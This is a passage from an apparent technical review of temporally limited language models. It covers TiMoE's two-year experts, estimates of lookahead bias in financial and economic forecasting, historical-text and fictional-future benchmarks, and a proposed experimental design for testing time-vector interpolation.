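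### Separate experts for two-year slices

*TiMoE* applies a date limit when someone uses the model. It divides 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trains a separate model, or expert, with 480 million parameters on each. For a question about year $t$, it switches off the later experts and takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' predictions:

$$P(\text{next token})=\sum_{k\le t}w_k\,P_k(\text{next token}),$$

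where $P_k$ is the prediction of expert $k$ and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. The weights can be equal, or a small network can choose them for each text. Because it averages predictions and not the experts' own weights, this works even though the experts come from separate training runs. The price is running up to six networks instead of one.

With all six experts switched on, the best version of *TiMoE* averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 47.8% for a typical single expert and 52.5% for one model trained on all the text. Combining the experts' predictions therefore recovers only part of the accuracy lost by splitting the data. On 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, *TiMoE* beat ordinary models with about 3 billion parameters by about 3%. Those models could rely only on the date in the prompt, while *TiMoE* could also switch off experts trained on later answers.

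Two-year slices are also a rather coarse limit. *TiMoE* describes using the expert whose slice matches the year of the question, but for a 2021 question, that expert's training data would include text from 2022.

### How large the bias is

With date-limited models, researchers can estimate how much a result improves because of later text. The table gives Sharpe ratios (average return relative to its variability; higher is better) for simulated trading on company news.

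| Comparison | Without later text | With later text |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT and Llama 3.1 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct and a larger chat model | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| DatedGPT, earlier versions and 2024 version | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues' models, earlier and 2024 versions | 3.37 | 3.52 |

He and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that lookahead bias is modest. The gap in the second comparison is much larger, but the larger model had trained on far more text, so the gap reflects both later knowledge and greater ability. They therefore treat 54% as a lower limit on the share of performance that remains without leaks.

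The last two rows, from Yan and colleagues, are fairer because they compare models of the same design. The earlier versions each judged only headlines from the year after their cutoff, while the 2024 version judged all the headlines. Later text raised the Sharpe ratio by 14% in one row and 4% in the other. Some of this gain could still reflect greater ability, because later versions of DatedGPT also do slightly better on general tests.

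Yan and colleagues' main figure, a "lookahead premium" in next-day returns, looks much bigger, at 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) for DatedGPT and 40.1 for Kelly and colleagues' models. They predicted returns from the earlier model's rating of a headline and the difference between the earlier and later models' ratings. The premium is the effect of that difference, so it doesn't measure how much better the later model is. The effect of DatedGPT's own rating rose only from 28.3 basis points with the earlier model to 33.0 with the later one. The premium can also be positive without any lookahead, because two imperfect readings of a headline usually predict better than one. Repeating the calculation with two models whose training data ends before the headlines would show how much this matters.

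In economic forecasting, the bias may be too small to measure. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated current growth partly from language models' readings of US central-bank documents. Using models with later training text changed the error by a few per cent, but with only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect differences below 8.8%, so it could have missed a real effect.

Even a modest bias matters for time vectors, because their effects are often modest too, like the 0.5% that interpolation gained T5-3B on news.

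### Writing from the past

If later knowledge makes it harder to represent an earlier period, historical models should have an advantage. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897.

They scored models in two ways. The likelihood test checks whether a model gives a real passage a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and another language model compares it with real passages and other reference answers. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

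| Model | Scoring | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, cutoff 1930 | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Likelihood | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | Likelihood | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | Free generation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
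| GPT-4o | Free generation | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free generation | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie led on likelihood but was far behind the best commercial models in free generation. The comparison with its twin shows that the training text caused the difference on likelihood, but not that the lack of later text did, because Talkie had also trained on far more text from the period. Fine-tuning Qwen on period text brought it close to Talkie at filling gaps, despite its modern pretraining. This result and Underwood and colleagues' earlier experiments on anachronism show that a model can learn a period's wording without losing what it learned from later text.

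Free generation depends heavily on general ability, and the results don't include Talkie's twin, so we can't tell from them whether the 1930 cutoff helped or hurt. The commercial models aren't fully convincing either, since the best score for writing in context was 71.7 on a scale where real passages average 90.

### Invented futures

Another way to get text that no base model has trained on is to make it up. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 fictional events set from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models generated the events, and people checked them for consistency. Because the events never happened, new models can't learn about them from real news, which soon ends up in training data.

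Zheng and colleagues taught 542 of the invented facts to three models. Their method trains on made-up news articles, then on pairs of good and bad answers to questions about the events. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way answered 73.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for methods that put the facts in the prompt. LoRA and another simple kind of fine-tuning on questions and answers scored about 12%.

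The design tests updating on unseen material where the details are invented, such as the wind speed of a fictional typhoon, because no model that already existed could have learned them. But the benchmark keeps known facts about scheduled events, such as venues, and general knowledge can help to answer its questions about likely consequences. Future models may also train on the published benchmark.

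Generated news would be less useful for testing time vectors, which are not among the methods in the main comparison. One could generate news for 2031 and 2033 and try to reach 2032 by interpolation, but whoever writes the articles decides how gradually the world changes. Success would show that interpolation works when someone has made the changes gradual. Testing whether it works for real changes still requires real dated text.

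### A fair test of time vectors

Most of the materials for such a test already exist. The news collection released with the original time vectors runs to the end of 2020, and the DatedGPT models are public. One could, for example, fine-tune the model with a 2013 cutoff on news from 2015 and 2019, then try to fill the gap from 2016 to 2018.

1. **Use a base model whose cutoff precedes every test period.** This rules out the possibility that pretraining covered the missing years. The 2019 articles will still mention some events from those years, but anyone filling a real gap would have that help too. No published study seems to have built time vectors on such a base. Dong and colleagues' AnnualBERT comes closest, but the later model in each pair had already trained on the missing year.

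2. **Score the unedited base model on every period.** This shows whether the edit improved on what the base could already do, which in the one-weight example was everything for one of the two bases. Kim and colleagues did this for retrievers. A base model can't classify tweets by party without labels, so there the comparison should be with a classifier trained on the oldest labels.

3. **Build the same vectors from a second base with a later cutoff.** The 2024 DatedGPT has the same design and about the same amount of training text. If interpolation closes as much of the gap with the 2013 base as with the 2024 one, pretraining on the missing years can't be the reason it works. If it works only with the 2024 base, the edit probably depends on knowledge that was already there. Scoring both bases on text from before 2013 would show how much they differ in general ability. Yan and colleagues and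 Arunkumar and colleagues compared cutoffs within one family of models, but for forecasts rather than time vectors.

4. **Make placebo vectors from text with shuffled dates.** Pool the 2015 and 2019 articles, split them at random into two sets of the original size, and fine-tune a model on each. Neither set now stands for a particular year, so any gain from averaging these two models over using one of them comes from averaging itself. The gain from averaging the real 2015 and 2019 models should be larger. The best mixture of the real models should also shift with the target year, while that of the placebo models shouldn't. Ilharco and colleagues' random vectors served a similar purpose for task vectors, but nobody seems to have published this test for time vectors. In classification, every period should also have the same balance of classes, as in one of Shin and colleagues' experiments with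 activations.

5. **Choose all settings in advance or from past data.** This rules out gains that come from searching for good coefficients with the target period's own results. The calendar gives equal weights for 2017, or one could tune the weights on an earlier gap. Madaan and colleagues' forecasts used past data for this, and Kim and colleagues tested mixtures set by the calendar.

Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the gains on news are so small that random variation could easily hide them or be mistaken for them. As in Arunkumar and colleagues' study, the results should include the smallest effect the test could have detected, so that readers can tell a failed method from a test that was too small.
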